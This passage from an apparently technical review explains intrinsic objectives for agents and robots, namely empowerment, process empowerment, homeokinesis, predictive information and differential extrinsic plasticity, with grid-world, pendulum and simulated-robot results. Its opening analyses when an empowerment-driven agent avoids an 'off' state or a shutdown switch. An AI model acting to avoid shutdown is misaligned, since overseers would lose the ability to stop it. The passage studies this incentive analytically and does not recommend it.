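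The agent will not enter the off state if any alternative scores above zero. It also slightly prefers ordinary open floor to a cell next to an off cell. The adjacent cell still offers 12 outcomes, because the off cell counts as one and the agent loses only the cell directly beyond it. From two moves away, the off cell doesn't lower the score.

From the corner, the agent that senses only its column moves two cells away from the side wall and then has no further preference, so it may stay against the north or south wall. It is indifferent between open floor and an east–west corridor. In a north–south corridor, none of its actions change the reading, so every cell there scores zero. Being off also scores zero, so the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid an off cell there. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) states that, in general, empowerment measured through a sensor equals empowerment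 over the states of the world only if the sensor distinguishes the end states that the agent would use.

The last row concerns a switch on open floor that turns the agent off after two more moves. Both of the moves that the agent considers still work, so stepping on the switch does not lower its score, and if the switch is in the cell where the walk from the corner ends, the agent will step on it. Its score then falls to 2.32 bits after one move and to zero after the next, whatever it does. An agent that looks three steps ahead would avoid the switch, because it can reach 25 cells (4.64 bits) from open floor but still only 13 from the switch. In this world, then, an empowerment-driven agent avoids being shut down only if the shutdown takes effect within its horizon.

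### Horizon, and how the agent chooses

The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that the calculation solves a separate problem for every state, and that each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions. The grid agent needs an eleven-step horizon to account for a shutdown ten moves away, which means about 49 million sequences. In a deterministic grid, a program can mark the reachable cells instead of listing the sequences, but this doesn't work when moves have random results.

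A short horizon also leaves large areas without any gradient. Deep inside a long corridor every cell scores 5, and a two-step agent has no reason to go either way until it is next to the cell at the mouth, which scores 7. A very long horizon has a similar effect. In a maze of 100 connected cells, an agent with a long enough horizon can reach every cell from any other, so all of them score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer any place. Adding memory can flatten the scores too. If the sensor also records every past action, every action sequence produces a different reading wherever the agent is.

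Between these extremes, the score often reflects the wider world's layout. Klyubin and colleagues found that the cells with high empowerment in their maze tended to be closer, on average, to all the other cells, even though the calculation covered only a few steps. Salge and colleagues caution that this can't hold in general, because the world may be quite different just beyond those steps.

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, proved a version of the connection. They replaced fixed action sequences with "skills", policies that can react to what happens, and replaced the fixed horizon with a random stopping time. Each skill then leads to a probability distribution over final states. They showed that empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the distributions the agent could produce. Distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,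 a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. On the open grid, the centre of the ball is the distribution that gives each of the 13 cells an equal chance, and each cell lies log₂ 13 bits from it. States with high empowerment are central in this sense, but not necessarily in the middle of the floor. In one of their grids, a key opened closed areas, and the agent picked it up before going to the centre of the room.

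Their experiments also show that the best location depends on the horizon. In a room divided by a wall with a narrow door, the door and the middle of each half scored high when the stopping time averaged one step. When it averaged 19 steps, only the door stood out, because an agent there can quickly reach either side.

Agents with identical empowerment scores can behave differently if they use different rules for choosing actions. For example, a room of three by three cells might have a corridor three cells long leading from the middle of one side to a large hall. The centre of the room offers 10 outcomes in two steps, more than any of its neighbours, so a greedy agent stays there although the hall offers 13. Ji and colleagues use a rule that maximises the discounted sum of empowerment over time. Under this rule, an agent with little discounting would leave the room, accepting lower scores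 in the corridor and making up the loss within about six steps of reaching the hall's open floor.

### From counting cells to continuous bodies

Counting outcomes doesn't work for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously. Without noise, the robot could encode an arbitrarily long message in the digits of a single motor command and read it back from its sensor, which makes the capacity infinite. Rounding the readings creates false differences. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves by 0.2 at a time while a program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent appears to have more influence at 1.5 than at 1.0, although the world is the same in both places.

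The usual solution is to add noise and limit the strength of the actions. In the simplest case, the noise has the same small size everywhere. It then lowers every state's score by about the same amount, so the ranking of states doesn't depend on the noise's exact size, as *C-STEP* (2026) shows for deterministic agents.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, set out a practical approximation. First they compute the path that the body would follow with its motors idle. They then treat the possible actions as small pushes away from that path and assume that the resulting deviations are proportional to the pushes:

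δx = F δa + noise

The matrix F contains the effect of every push on the final state. If the agent senses only part of that state, a sensor matrix C selects the part, and CF replaces F. They also assume that the pushes and the noise are Gaussian. This turns the problem into one that communication engineers have already solved, because the matrix splits into independent channels, each with its own gain g_i:

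E ≈ max ½ Σ log₂(1 + g_i² P_i / N)

N is the strength of the noise, and P_i is the power that the agent puts into channel i, with a fixed total P. (For several agents in one world, Shah and colleagues treat the others' actions as interference in the channel.)

The best allocation of power follows a procedure called water-filling. Power goes first to the channel with the highest gain. Each further unit there adds less than the one before, so at some point it becomes worth using the next channel too. For example, with N = 1 and squared gains of 4 and 1, the first 0.75 units all go to the stronger channel, and the two channels share any further power equally.

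A large capacity in a continuous world may have little practical use. A robot that can place its finger at 1,024 distinguishable positions within one millimetre has 10 bits of empowerment, far more than the agent on the open grid, but few goals depend on differences that small. Ji and colleagues proved that in continuous worlds, if the reward varies smoothly, empowerment can grow without limit while the agent's skills all earn nearly the same reward. They also proved that in finite worlds, if rewards are random and favour no state over another, empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward to an agent that can pick its best skill afterwards. Even in these finite worlds, the state with the higher empowerment does not always have the higher reward.

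### Sensitivity and unstable points

The Gaussian approximation also shows which physical states should score highest. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, write the effect of an action at step r on the state at a later step s as a product:

∂x_s/∂a_r = J_(s−1) · … · J_(r+1) · G

G is the motor's immediate effect on the body. Each J is the Jacobian of the uncontrolled dynamics at one step, and it stretches or shrinks the deviation left by the previous steps. Every entry of F has this form, so empowerment is high where the body's own dynamics amplify the agent's pushes.

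Tiomkin and colleagues define a generalised empowerment, in which the agent may act for a while, wait, and then observe a stretch of the outcome. One brief action followed by a very long wait gives a quantity closely related to the Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly small deviations grow in a dynamical system. This quantity includes only deviations that the agent can cause, rather than deviations in every direction. If the agent acts once and then observes the whole path that follows, the result resembles causal entropic forcing, an earlier proposal that an agent should maximise the variety of its future paths, except that it leaves out variety the agent can't control.

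A pendulum shows why this favours unstable states. When the pendulum is nearly upright, gravity carries it further in whichever direction it starts to move, while near the bottom gravity pulls it back. According to the linearised equations for a pendulum one metre long, a push that adds 0.1 radians per second shifts its position half a second later by 0.073 radians near the top, but only by 0.032 near the bottom. The same motor therefore produces a wider range of outcomes at the top, and the agent can tell them apart more easily. An empowerment-driven agent should swing the pendulum up and keep it there, although its objective doesn't include being upright.

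This forecast depends on where the noise enters. Tiomkin and colleagues point out that random forces on the pendulum are amplified in the same way as the motor's pushes. If those forces were the only noise and the agent sensed only the angle, signal and noise would grow together and every position would score the same. The top scores higher because the model also includes observation noise, which has a fixed size and so matters less as the movements get larger.

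Tiomkin and colleagues simulated an agent controlling a one-kilogram pendulum with a motor limited to 1 newton-metre. Gravity can exert almost ten times that torque, so the motor could hold the pendulum only about six degrees from hanging, and the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. The agent looked half a second ahead and chose its torques greedily. It drove the motor at full strength for about 13 seconds until the pendulum reached the top, then balanced it there with very small torques. With the two other versions of the objective, the swing-up took about 10 seconds.

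They also tried two harder bodies. One was a double pendulum with a weak motor only at the joint between its links. In a 30-second run, it went from hanging straight down to balancing with both links upright, which surprised the researchers because that motor can't move the pendulum in every direction. The other was a pole on a cart ten times its mass, where the agent could push only the cart. The agent raised the pole and kept it up in a 20-second run.

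These runs support the link to sensitivity, but the agent had the exact equations of motion and the researchers report only one run for each setting. Other researchers had seen empowerment swing up a simple pendulum years earlier, so here the theory partly explains a known result. For a new body, the theory points to the states where small pushes by the agent have the largest effects. It is less certain that a greedy agent will reach them. The pendulum has to pass through lower-scoring states on its way up, and it does so because it can't stop in mid-swing. Salge and colleagues call it an open question which systems allow local improvements to lead to the highest score. Tiomkin and colleagues doubt that greedy empowerment could control something as complex as a humanoid robot.

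The prediction also depends on the strength of the motor. Suppose state X has one channel with a squared gain of 9, state Y has two channels with squared gains of 4, and N is 1. At a power of 1, X scores 1.66 bits and Y scores 1.58. At a power of 10, X scores 3.25 and Y scores 4.39. The order reverses at a power of 1.25, because an agent needs enough power to make good use of a second channel. Salge and colleagues describe this reversal in the pendulum. With more power, a ridge of high scores appeared around the hanging position, and the pendulum stayed at the bottom, because a strong motor can reach all the relevant states from there without swinging. Empowerment therefore predicts that an agent will balance at an unstable point only if its motor is weak.

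### Letting the agent react

The original definition of empowerment is open-loop, meaning it scores a state by sequences of actions that the agent would carry out without reacting to what it observes. Letting the agent react makes no difference in a deterministic world, since the actions already determine everything that happens. Salge and colleagues expected it to make little difference in most other worlds too. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) describes worlds where the difference is large.

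One of them is a grid with a small area on the left, a wide area on the right, and a narrow bridge between them. Water on both sides of the bridge kills the agent, and at each step a wind may move it to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment is calculated over action sequences fixed in advance, so the agent can't correct its course if the wind moves it. Many of these sequences end in the water, where empowerment is zero, so empowerment decreases towards the middle of the bridge and a greedy agent stays on the left.

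Process empowerment replaces the fixed sequences with policies, in which each action may depend on everything the agent has sensed and done since the start:

E_PR(s₀) = max over policies of I(S(T+1); S(1),…,S(T), A(0),…,A(T) | s₀)

On the windy bridge this score rises steadily from left to right, so a greedy agent will cross. The two measures agree when there is no wind, as they should. Both fall as the wind gets stronger, but open-loop empowerment falls faster.

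Tiomkin, Salge and Polani then combined empowerment with simple instructions like those someone might write for an easier version of a task. In one test, the instructions moved the agent to the right along a hallway containing a horseshoe-shaped obstacle, which would trap it in one of three rows. At each step the agent followed either the instructions or the empowerment gradient, with a fixed probability for each. Without noise, both kinds of empowerment led it around the obstacle. With a 20 per cent chance of a random move at each step, only process empowerment did, with the same three-step lookahead. In another test, the instructions drove the agent around a racetrack but pushed it off in a few places. At a noise level of 25 per cent, process empowerment largely kept it on the track, while open-loop empowerment almost completely failed. The researchers designed these worlds to bring out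 the difference, so the results don't show how often it matters elsewhere.

They acknowledge a flaw in the new measure. It includes what the agent observes along the way, some of which may have nothing to do with its actions. Suppose a fair coin lands in front of an agent whose motors are disconnected, and stays in view. The first sight of the coin predicts the later one perfectly, so process empowerment is 1 bit even though the agent can't influence anything. Open-loop empowerment is zero. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses directed information instead, which at each step includes only what the actions add to what earlier observations predict. This is zero in the coin example.

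Process empowerment also takes more computation, because the program has to search over policies instead of action sequences. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani give an algorithm for finite worlds and leave continuous ones to future work.

### What the agent doesn't know

The scores so far are for an agent that knows the rules of its world and its current state. A real agent calculates its scores from its forward model, and Salge and colleagues describe the result as the agent's approximation of its own empowerment.

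Not knowing the current state can remove empowerment entirely. Suppose a robot has two actions, left and right, and its controls are reversed half the time. If it knows whether they are reversed, it can choose which side to reach and has 1 bit of empowerment. If it doesn't know, each action is equally likely to lead to either side, and its empowerment is zero. A sensor that shows whether the controls are reversed would restore the full bit without any change to the motors.

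Uncertainty about the rules has a similar effect. If the robot has never tried its actions in a room, its model may predict almost random results there and give the room a low score. The robot then stays away and never collects the experience that would correct the model. Salge and colleagues ask how an agent could distinguish truly random places from ones it hasn't learned about. Empowerment gives the agent no reason to find out, because it rewards only control the agent already knows it has, so a designer who wants exploration has to add it separately.

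A model can also assign high probability to outcomes that won't happen. If it represents a locked door as open, unreachable outcomes will draw the agent to the door. If it represents an off cell in the middle of a room as ordinary floor, that cell scores 3.70 bits, and the agent may step on it even with a long horizon and a perfect sensor. An observer needs to know what the agent's model contains, including its mistakes, to predict the agent's behaviour.

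## Simulated robots driven by homeokinesis and predictive information

Nobody can work out scores in advance for a many-jointed robot driven by homeokinesis or predictive information, as they can for the empowerment grids, so researchers have mostly built the body in a physics simulator, switched on the learning rule and watched. The experiments vary a lot in quality. A few include repeated runs and a comparison with the learning switched off, while others consist only of a video and a short description.

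### The ARMBAND

The ARMBAND is a simulated closed band with 12 hinges and 6 sliding joints. Martius and colleagues gave each joint a motor, a position sensor and a one-neuron controller whose only input is that sensor's reading. The joints can therefore affect each other only by pushing and pulling through the body.

The motors are deliberately weak. Strong motors would hold the band in a near-circle whenever the neurons' outputs were zero, and a near-circle rolls at the slightest push. With weak motors, the band sags under its own weight and can travel only if the joints keep changing its shape in a coordinated way.

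Martius and colleagues first kept the neurons' feedback strength fixed and their biases at zero, and found no feedback strength at which the band travelled far. They then switched on the predictive information rule, which makes a lone neuron flip back and forth between its two states. They measured how far the band travelled in 10 simulated minutes on an empty plane, with 10 runs at each learning rate. The band hardly moved below a threshold rate, but rolled at a wide range of rates above it. When they set the learning rate to zero while the band was rolling, it stopped, and it started again when they restored the rate.

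The band therefore rolls because its controllers keep changing, not because the learning rule found one that could roll it by itself. The mathematics of the single neuron helps to explain why the band stopped, since a neuron with a frozen bias tends to stay in its current state. But it doesn't give the threshold for 18 coupled joints, or show that their flipping will produce rolling rather than an aimless wobble. Martius and colleagues learned both by running the simulator.

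They also recorded 40 seconds of movement between two walls with an obstacle on the floor. The band rolled into one wall, reversed, climbed over the obstacle, hit the other wall and came back. A sagging band doesn't bounce like a ball, so they attribute the reversal to the learning rule, which responds when a joint can't reach its commanded position. Several times the band jumped instead of rolling. Other researchers had already evolved a controller that rolls the ARMBAND in a chosen direction, but this took many generations and a score designed for the task. With the predictive information rule, the band rolled right away, though nobody had chosen its direction.

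### The HUMANOID

The HUMANOID is a simulated human figure with 17 motor-driven joints. Martius and colleagues gave it one controller that takes only the joint angles as input and connects every joint sensor to every motor. They placed the figure on flat ground, hung it from a bungee-like spring, attached it to a high bar and put it in a narrow pit. In each setting they started it once upright, once tilted forward by half a degree and once tilted forward by five degrees. Each of the 12 runs lasted 40 simulated minutes. The simulation had no noise, and every run began with the same controller, which had already gone through a learning phase on the bungee.

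Martius and colleagues recorded the controller's connection strengths every second and grouped the runs by how similar their average strengths were. The three runs from each environment ended up together. A random division of the 12 runs into four groups of three would match the environments about once in 15,400 tries. But the three runs in each environment also began in almost the same physical state, so more varied starting poses might have weakened the grouping.

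These clusters allow a limited forecast. After seeing one run in the pit, we can expect the average controller from the next pit run to be more like the first run's than like one from the high bar. This forecast comes from having seen an earlier run, not from the objective. It also covers only the controller's connection strengths, which wouldn't tell us how the figure will move. The controllers from the ground and the bungee were fairly similar, yet Martius and colleagues thought the behaviour in the two settings looked quite different.

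In a second analysis, Martius and colleagues measured how many independent patterns the movement contains. They cut a 40-minute bungee recording into chunks and applied principal component analysis, which finds combinations of joint angles that vary together. They then counted how many combinations they needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation. Short chunks needed few combinations and longer chunks needed more. The figure seems to perform one simple coordinated movement for a while and then change to another. Comparisons between 10-second chunks support this, since neighbouring chunks were similar and some movements came back later.

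Any smooth movement looks simple over a short enough time, because even a complicated swing is nearly a straight line for a fraction of a second, so the comparison runs are important. Random motor commands produced movement with more dimensions, as one would expect if the learning rule coordinates the joints. With the learning rate at zero, the behaviour was less complex than with learning on. The analysis supports a forecast that the HUMANOID will show temporary, coordinated modes, but not which modes or in what order. Martius and colleagues say that each robot's development depends "decisively" on its particular experiences.

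### Chains of robots

A fixed controller is enough to make some bodies travel. For example, a chain of two-wheeled robots joined by passive hinges can move if enough of them drive in the same direction at once. *Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots* (2008) considered predictive information both as a measure of such behaviour and as an objective. Der, Martius and their collaborators published recordings of the chain at different settings, with notes, in *Videos* from the Research Network for Self-Organization of Robot Behavior. In these recordings, each robot senses only its two wheel speeds and computes its motor commands from them, using the same fixed weights as its neighbours.

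When the weight from each wheel's speed to its own motor was 0.8, the robots jittered incoherently. At 1.4 they were very active, but the chain was stuck in one pattern. Predictive information was low in both cases and high at a weight of 1.0 with a cross-connection of 0.07 between the wheels. With those settings, the robots reacted to their neighbours' tugs and the chain moved around the arena.

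These numbers agree well with the one-neuron theory. With the cross-connection, the effective feedback is 1.07 when a robot's wheels turn together and 0.93 when they turn in opposite directions. Only the first is above the threshold of 1, so each robot should tend to keep driving straight but soon stop turning on the spot. Here a short calculation does point to a useful setting, at least if the wheels follow their commands closely.

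In *Higher coordination with less control*, Zahedi, Ay and Der (2010) let the robots learn instead. They simulated a single robot and chains of three and five, each robot 10 centimetres across, in an empty arena of eight by eight metres. Each robot had either one controller for both wheels or a separate controller for each wheel. The controllers sorted wheel speeds into four ranges and chose actions from a table of probabilities, which the learning rule adjusted to increase predictive information. The rule's step size shrank over time, so these robots, unlike the ARMBAND, could settle on a final behaviour. Each of the six configurations ran for about 27.5 simulated hours.

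Zahedi and colleagues calculated these values, in bits per robot, from the recorded wheel speeds:

| Controllers | 1 robot | 3 robots | 5 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per robot | 2.60 | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| One per wheel | 4.01 | 2.25 | 2.39 |

The simpler controllers, which each drove one wheel, reached higher predictive information in every case. Robots with these controllers also explored better, which the researchers measured by how evenly the middle robot's position spread over 400 patches of floor. The chain of five robots with ten controllers covered the arena fastest, followed by the chain of three with six. Zahedi and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because a single-wheel controller has less information and a longer chain disturbs each robot more.

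Zahedi and colleagues explain the long, uninterrupted trails using the learned tables. In the chain of three, a fast-turning wheel keeps its direction with a probability of about 0.6 at each step. The chain reverses only if at least two robots switch, which means four wheels at once, with a probability of roughly 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent. A chain of five would need six wheels to switch, with a probability of about 0.4 per cent, so it should reverse about six times less often. The longer chain did leave longer trails. They worked out this explanation after seeing the trails, but someone could test it by predicting how often a chain of seven will reverse before running it.

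The same experiments show two ways that predicting behaviour from the objective alone can fail. The single robot had the highest predictive information, but the chains explored faster, so a higher value of the objective did not mean more exploration across different bodies. The second failure involves a single controller for both wheels, which can do everything that two separate controllers can but ended up with lower predictive information. Zahedi and colleagues combined the two learned single-wheel tables into one table for the whole robot and let it learn for another million steps. The table hardly changed and kept its high value. Learning from scratch had not found this better solution, so a prediction based on the maximum would have been wrong about this robot's behaviour.

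The number of speed ranges, set at four, also matters. Zahedi and colleagues tried between 3 and 30 ranges, and the robots coordinated less when there were more than eight. They describe one set of trajectories for each configuration, so it is hard to tell how much another run would differ. They also warn that an increase in average predictive information doesn't by itself show how the behaviour has changed.

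### Snake-like robots

*A Sensor-Based Learning Algorithm for the Self-Organization of Robot Behavior* (Hesse, Martius and colleagues, 2009) applies homeokinesis to a "skidding snake", a chain of ten heavy spheres. The controller senses only the head's velocity and can apply a horizontal force, in any direction, only to the head. This force is too weak to drag the body.

For about three simulated minutes the head made small sideways movements and the tail swayed passively. Meanwhile the controller became more sensitive, until it began to amplify the swaying. The whole snake then started to spin around its centre. The spheres in its two halves rolled in opposite directions, and their rapid rotation made the body as stiff as a stick. A collision with a wall slowed the spinning for a while.

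During the spinning, the matrix that describes the controller and forward model together came close to a rotation matrix. The theory of loops with two sensors leads us to expect this kind of oscillation, so a forecaster might reasonably have guessed that the head would move in circles. Predicting that a loose string of beads would turn into a spinning stick would have required a good knowledge of the body's mechanics. Hesse and colleagues describe a single run in detail. Recordings of three other snakes show each passing through several rotation speeds, none of which lasted.

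Similar behaviour in a different snake-like robot gives some reason to doubt how much these behaviours depend on the objective. In *Embodied robots driven by self-organized environmental feedback*, Kubandt, Nowak and colleagues (2019) simulated a chain of two-wheeled segments with one neuron per wheel. The neurons follow another principle, which produces a self-sustaining rhythm in the loop between each wheel and its neuron. This robot also reverses when it hits a wall. It pushes movable blocks around, turns when it climbs a slope and wiggles like a snake at higher speeds.

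Reversal at walls is therefore weak evidence for predictive information in particular. It may be common in robots whose motors have separate, sensitive controllers and affect each other through the body. To find out what an objective contributes, researchers would have to test several rules in the same body, which these studies did not do.

### Climbing and wrestling in The Playful Machine

In the summary of *The Playful Machine*, Der and Martius report that homeokinetic humanoid robots "develop climbing behaviors" after falling into a pit and "engage in wrestling-like scenarios" when they meet an opponent. Der and Martius also describe a snake-like robot that coils and jumps.

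The Research Network for Self-Organization of Robot Behavior is more cautious in the notes that accompany the videos, writing that the humanoid in the pit develops movements after some time that "may help it to get out of the impasse". Its sensors measure only its joint angles, so it has no information about where the pit ends or whether it is making progress. As with the dog at the barriers, its limbs keep moving against whatever they touch, and some of those movements happen to lift the body. In some of the humanoid simulations, gravity was also half as strong as on Earth.

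The two wrestling humanoids can detect each other only when a joint fails to reach its target angle. In the videos they grip each other and struggle. According to the notes, this is partly due to friction but "essentially" due to a fault in the physics engine, the program that calculates forces and collisions. After a heavy collision, the engine let the bodies sink into each other and stick together. The researchers write that they had not expected the fighting. Even a forecaster who understood the learning rule and real mechanics would have missed it, because a software error was part of the cause.

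Observers chose words like "wrestling" and "self-rescue" after watching the robots. These words suggest an opponent or an aim, neither of which the controller represents. The videos are also selected. Those of the "zoo", an arena full of different simulated creatures, are excerpts from several one-hour runs, with no count of how often each behaviour appeared. The videos are good enough evidence that a behaviour can happen, but they give little idea of how likely it is. A stronger test would be to list the movements expected of a new body beforehand, simulate that body many times from different starting states, and have people who don't know the list describe what they see.

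The evidence is better for a more general forecast, that robots will develop controlled activity without being given a task. After nearly 30 experiments, Der and Martius (2012) conclude in *Discussion and Perspectives* that the answer to whether they achieved this is "a clear yes". The variety of robot bodies they tested supports this conclusion. Long-bodied wheeled robots, for example, kept moving without getting stuck in overcrowded arenas, even in very long runs.

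Engineers now rely on this regularity. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (2026) describes a program that evolves robot bodies, starting from 100 random designs. The program uses homeokinesis to control each new body because it requires only the number of sensors and motors, not knowledge of what the body can do. It scores each robot by the share of floor tiles the robot visits. The researchers expect a two-wheeled robot to drive in lines or circles or rotate on the spot, but they don't say which it will do. A good body that happens to rotate on the spot would get a poor score, so uncertainty about the robot's behavior also makes the evaluation of its design uncertain.

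### Measuring behaviour that has no goal

Distance and speed are obvious measures for a robot that is supposed to walk. In *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, Martius and Olbrich (2015) wanted a measure for robots without a task that didn't depend on someone naming the behaviour. They started with the predictive information of a sensor recording, also called excess entropy when the recording is long, and found that its value depends heavily on the resolution.

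A joint that swings regularly shows why. If we record its angle more precisely, the past readings also predict the future ones more precisely, and the predictive information rises although the movement is the same. For a noise-free movement at fine resolution ε, the excess entropy is approximately

E(ε) ≈ constant − D ln ε

where D is the dimension of the movement, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe its current state. A regular swing has a dimension of 1, because its phase is enough. Making the resolution ten times finer adds 2.3 nats for each dimension. Noise puts a limit on this growth.

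Martius and Olbrich then divided the excess entropy into parts by calculating how much each additional reading from further in the past reduces the uncertainty about the next one. The first few readings establish the present state, and their contribution is the "state complexity". The contribution of still earlier readings is the "memory complexity". Together these make up the "core complexity", which excludes a remaining part that depends on the resolution. This allows them to distinguish a movement that is only larger, or recorded more finely, from one with more dimensions or a more intricate structure in time.

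Martius and Olbrich tested the measures on a snake with 14 motor-driven degrees of freedom and an insect-like robot, the HEXAPOD, with 18. Both robots used Der's simplified variant of the predictive information rule. The snake usually settled into either crawling or rolling sideways, and an outside push could switch it from one to the other. They recorded about five hours of each movement from one joint sensor. At coarse resolution, both movements have a dimension of about 1, so a single phase nearly describes them. At fine resolution, the dimension of crawling rises to about 2.5. Crawling also has a higher core complexity than rolling, 0.94 ± 0.16 nats against 0.69 ± 0.14, although the ranges overlap.

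The HEXAPOD moved up and down after two minutes of learning, showed signs of jumping after four and jumped with its whole body after eight. Martius and Olbrich froze the controller at each stage and recorded a million readings. At coarse resolution, the dimension rose from 1.25 to 3.36 and then 3.45, while core complexity rose from 0.85 to 3.91 and then 4.79 nats. The early increase is clear, but the later one is within the uncertainty. A standard estimate of predictive information at the finest resolution fell instead, from about 9 nats to 5.5 and then 4, because the later movements were noisier. Whether a robot has increased its predictive information, as it is supposed to, can therefore depend on how finely an observer measures it.

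Martius and Olbrich also point out that maximising predictive information over all possible behaviours would lead to movements with as many dimensions as possible. The actual robots move in low-dimensional patterns because the researchers use local and simplified rules, so anyone who took the objective literally would have predicted the wrong kind of movement.

These measures could make forecasts of the general regime easier to test, since researchers could specify a range for the dimension or core complexity before a run. To tell whether a predicted mode had appeared, they would still need a description of the movement itself, because a crawling robot and a swimming one could have the same values.

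### Steering with small signals

In guided self-organisation, a designer adds a weak signal to homeokinesis to make a desired movement more likely, without specifying it in full. Martius, Der and Herrmann combine the two in each update of the controller:

change = (1 − γ) × homeokinetic step + γ × guiding step

The guiding step, rescaled to be comparable to the homeokinetic step, reduces the difference between the motors' values and a set of target values. The parameter γ sets the balance between the two steps, from homeokinesis alone at 0 to guidance alone at 1.

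They tried this on a simpler version of the armband, a ring with 13 hinges. Without guidance, the ring rolled slowly and equally often in both directions. To guide it, they set each motor's target to the current value of the motor six places away, either clockwise or anticlockwise. They ran the simulation for 30 minutes, five times at each strength of guidance. With the guidance strength γ at only 0.003, the ring soon rolled steadily in one direction. When they switched between clockwise and anticlockwise targets every five minutes, the ring changed direction shortly after each switch.

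The signal only makes one of two equivalent directions more likely, while the body and homeokinesis produce the movement. The targets don't describe rolling, since a ring that met them perfectly would have the same value at all 13 motors, which doesn't happen when it rolls. This explains why the ring slowed down when the guidance (γ) was too strong. Eight of the 13 connections were enough for full performance, and rings with up to 40 joints learned about as quickly.

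This experiment comes closer to a real forecast than most work on unguided robots. Martius, Der and Herrmann could predict the direction each arrangement would produce and then compare it with the measured velocity. The two were strongly correlated with moderate guidance and uncorrelated without guidance.

Guidance can also produce movements that are rare under homeokinesis alone. Martius, Der and Herrmann simulated a ball that rolls by shifting three weights inside it. They rewarded fast turning about a vertical axis by slowing the controller's learning, and sped up learning when the ball wasn't turning quickly. They compared 20 one-hour runs with this reward to 20 without it. The unrewarded ball rarely spun, whereas nearly all the rewarded runs had a high average rate of turning. The ball's forward model at first predicts a tight curve badly, and the resulting large error normally changes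 the controller enough to end the curve before it becomes a spin. Slowing the controller's learning gives the forward model time to improve its predictions, and the ball can then spin for several minutes.

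## Physical robots and the people who watch them

Simulated motors usually respond instantly and consistently, whereas real motors lag, joints stick and parts wear out. The learning rules contain no terms for these problems. Der and Martius (2015), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, nevertheless called the gap between simulation and hardware a minor problem, because the movements in their simulations persisted despite changes to the physics of the robot and its surroundings. That paper reports only simulations, so the claim still needed testing on physical robots.

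One such machine is the "rocking stamper", a trunk with a pole that two motors tilt. Its four infrared sensors point at the floor and show only roughly how the body is moving. The Research Network for Self-Organization of Robot Behavior used the same homeokinetic controller and learning rule as in simulation, adjusted for delays, and the stamper developed rocking and walk-like movements. When the researchers disabled some of the sensors, the controller stopped depending on them in less than a minute. The general forecast of active, coordinated movement was therefore correct for a real body with poor sensors, though the evidence again consists of short videos.

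### Stumpy and its acceleration sensors

*Self-Exploration of the Stumpy Robot with Predictive Information Maximization* (Martius, Jahn and colleagues, 2014) reported the first test of the predictive information rule on a real robot. Stumpy is an upright T on a base. One joint swings the T above the base, which makes the robot hop, and another turns the crossbar, which steers it. Its only sensors were accelerometers, whose readings were noisy, with sharp peaks.

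Stumpy travelled in straight lines and curves, turned on the spot and often fell over. In one recording it covered ground quickly with small movements. In another it swung slowly from side to side, bringing its top back to the centre just before it would have tipped. The researchers also stood it in a wok weighted with books, where it rotated. They stopped it by hand after 26 seconds, and it started rotating again.

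During the turning trial, Stumpy tipped over after about two minutes and stopped moving when someone picked it up. The Research Network attributes this to the acceleration sensors, whose readings stay nearly constant while someone holds the robot. This also follows from the equations, because constant sensor values produce constant motor commands, which keep the joints still. Both terms of the predictive information rule depend on unexpected changes in the readings, so the controller hardly changes either. Martius and colleagues leave open whether the robot would have started moving again with more time to adapt.

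Someone who took the objective literally would have predicted the opposite. Constant readings contain no predictive information, so being held is about the worst state for a robot that maximises predictive information, and an agent that planned ahead would struggle to get free. But Stumpy's learning rule only amplifies deviations that are already present and doesn't compare the robot's state with better ones.

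With other sensors, the robot might well have kept moving. Der's suspended dog, which had angle sensors in its joints, swung its legs because every small leg movement still changed a reading, though the dog used homeokinesis, so the comparison isn't exact. The Research Network had a wheeled robot that at first sensed only the speed of its wheels. When the researchers added the speed of a ball in its camera image, the robot developed what they describe as a ball-playing mode. A forecaster therefore needs to know a robot's sensors as well as its objective and body.

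### A learning rule without an objective

Differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), which Der and Martius introduced in 2015, changes the controller without calculating any objective. It is a variant of Hebbian learning. In the plain form, the connection C_ij from sensor j to motor i grows in proportion to a_i s_j, and the robots settle into fixed postures. An older variant uses the rates of change instead, ȧ_i ṡ_j. A robot with silent motors then learns nothing even if someone pushes it, because ȧ_i is zero. DEP replaces the motor's own rate of change with an estimate based on how the sensors respond:

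τĊ_ij = (Mṡ′)_i ṡ_j − C_ij

s′ stands for the sensor values a moment later. The matrix M is an inverse model, which maps changes in the sensors back to the motor commands that probably caused them. The last term makes old correlations fade over a time τ.

If each motor has one sensor, M can simply match each sensor to its motor. Suppose that whenever a robot's left knee bends, the body's weight pulls the right hip along a moment later. The product of the two changes is positive, so the connection from the knee sensor to the hip motor grows. The next time the knee bends, the hip motor pushes the hip in the direction it was already going. Der and Martius describe this as "chaining together what changes together".

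The program also rescales C at every step to a size set by a gain, κ. Movement dies out if κ is too small and becomes chaotic if κ is very large. Der and Martius simulated a six-legged robot with DEP and with the older variant. When they disturbed the robot strongly after 45 seconds, its behaviour changed only with DEP.

Unlike the gradient rules for the time-loop error and predictive information, DEP needs no matrix inversion and has no quantity to increase. Strictly speaking it isn't an intrinsic objective, and we can't ask which behaviour would maximise it. We can ask which movements the rule leaves unchanged. Apart from the rescaling, C stops changing on average when

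C = M⟨ṡ′ṡᵀ⟩

where the angle brackets denote an average over time. In other words, a lasting movement has to regenerate its own controller.

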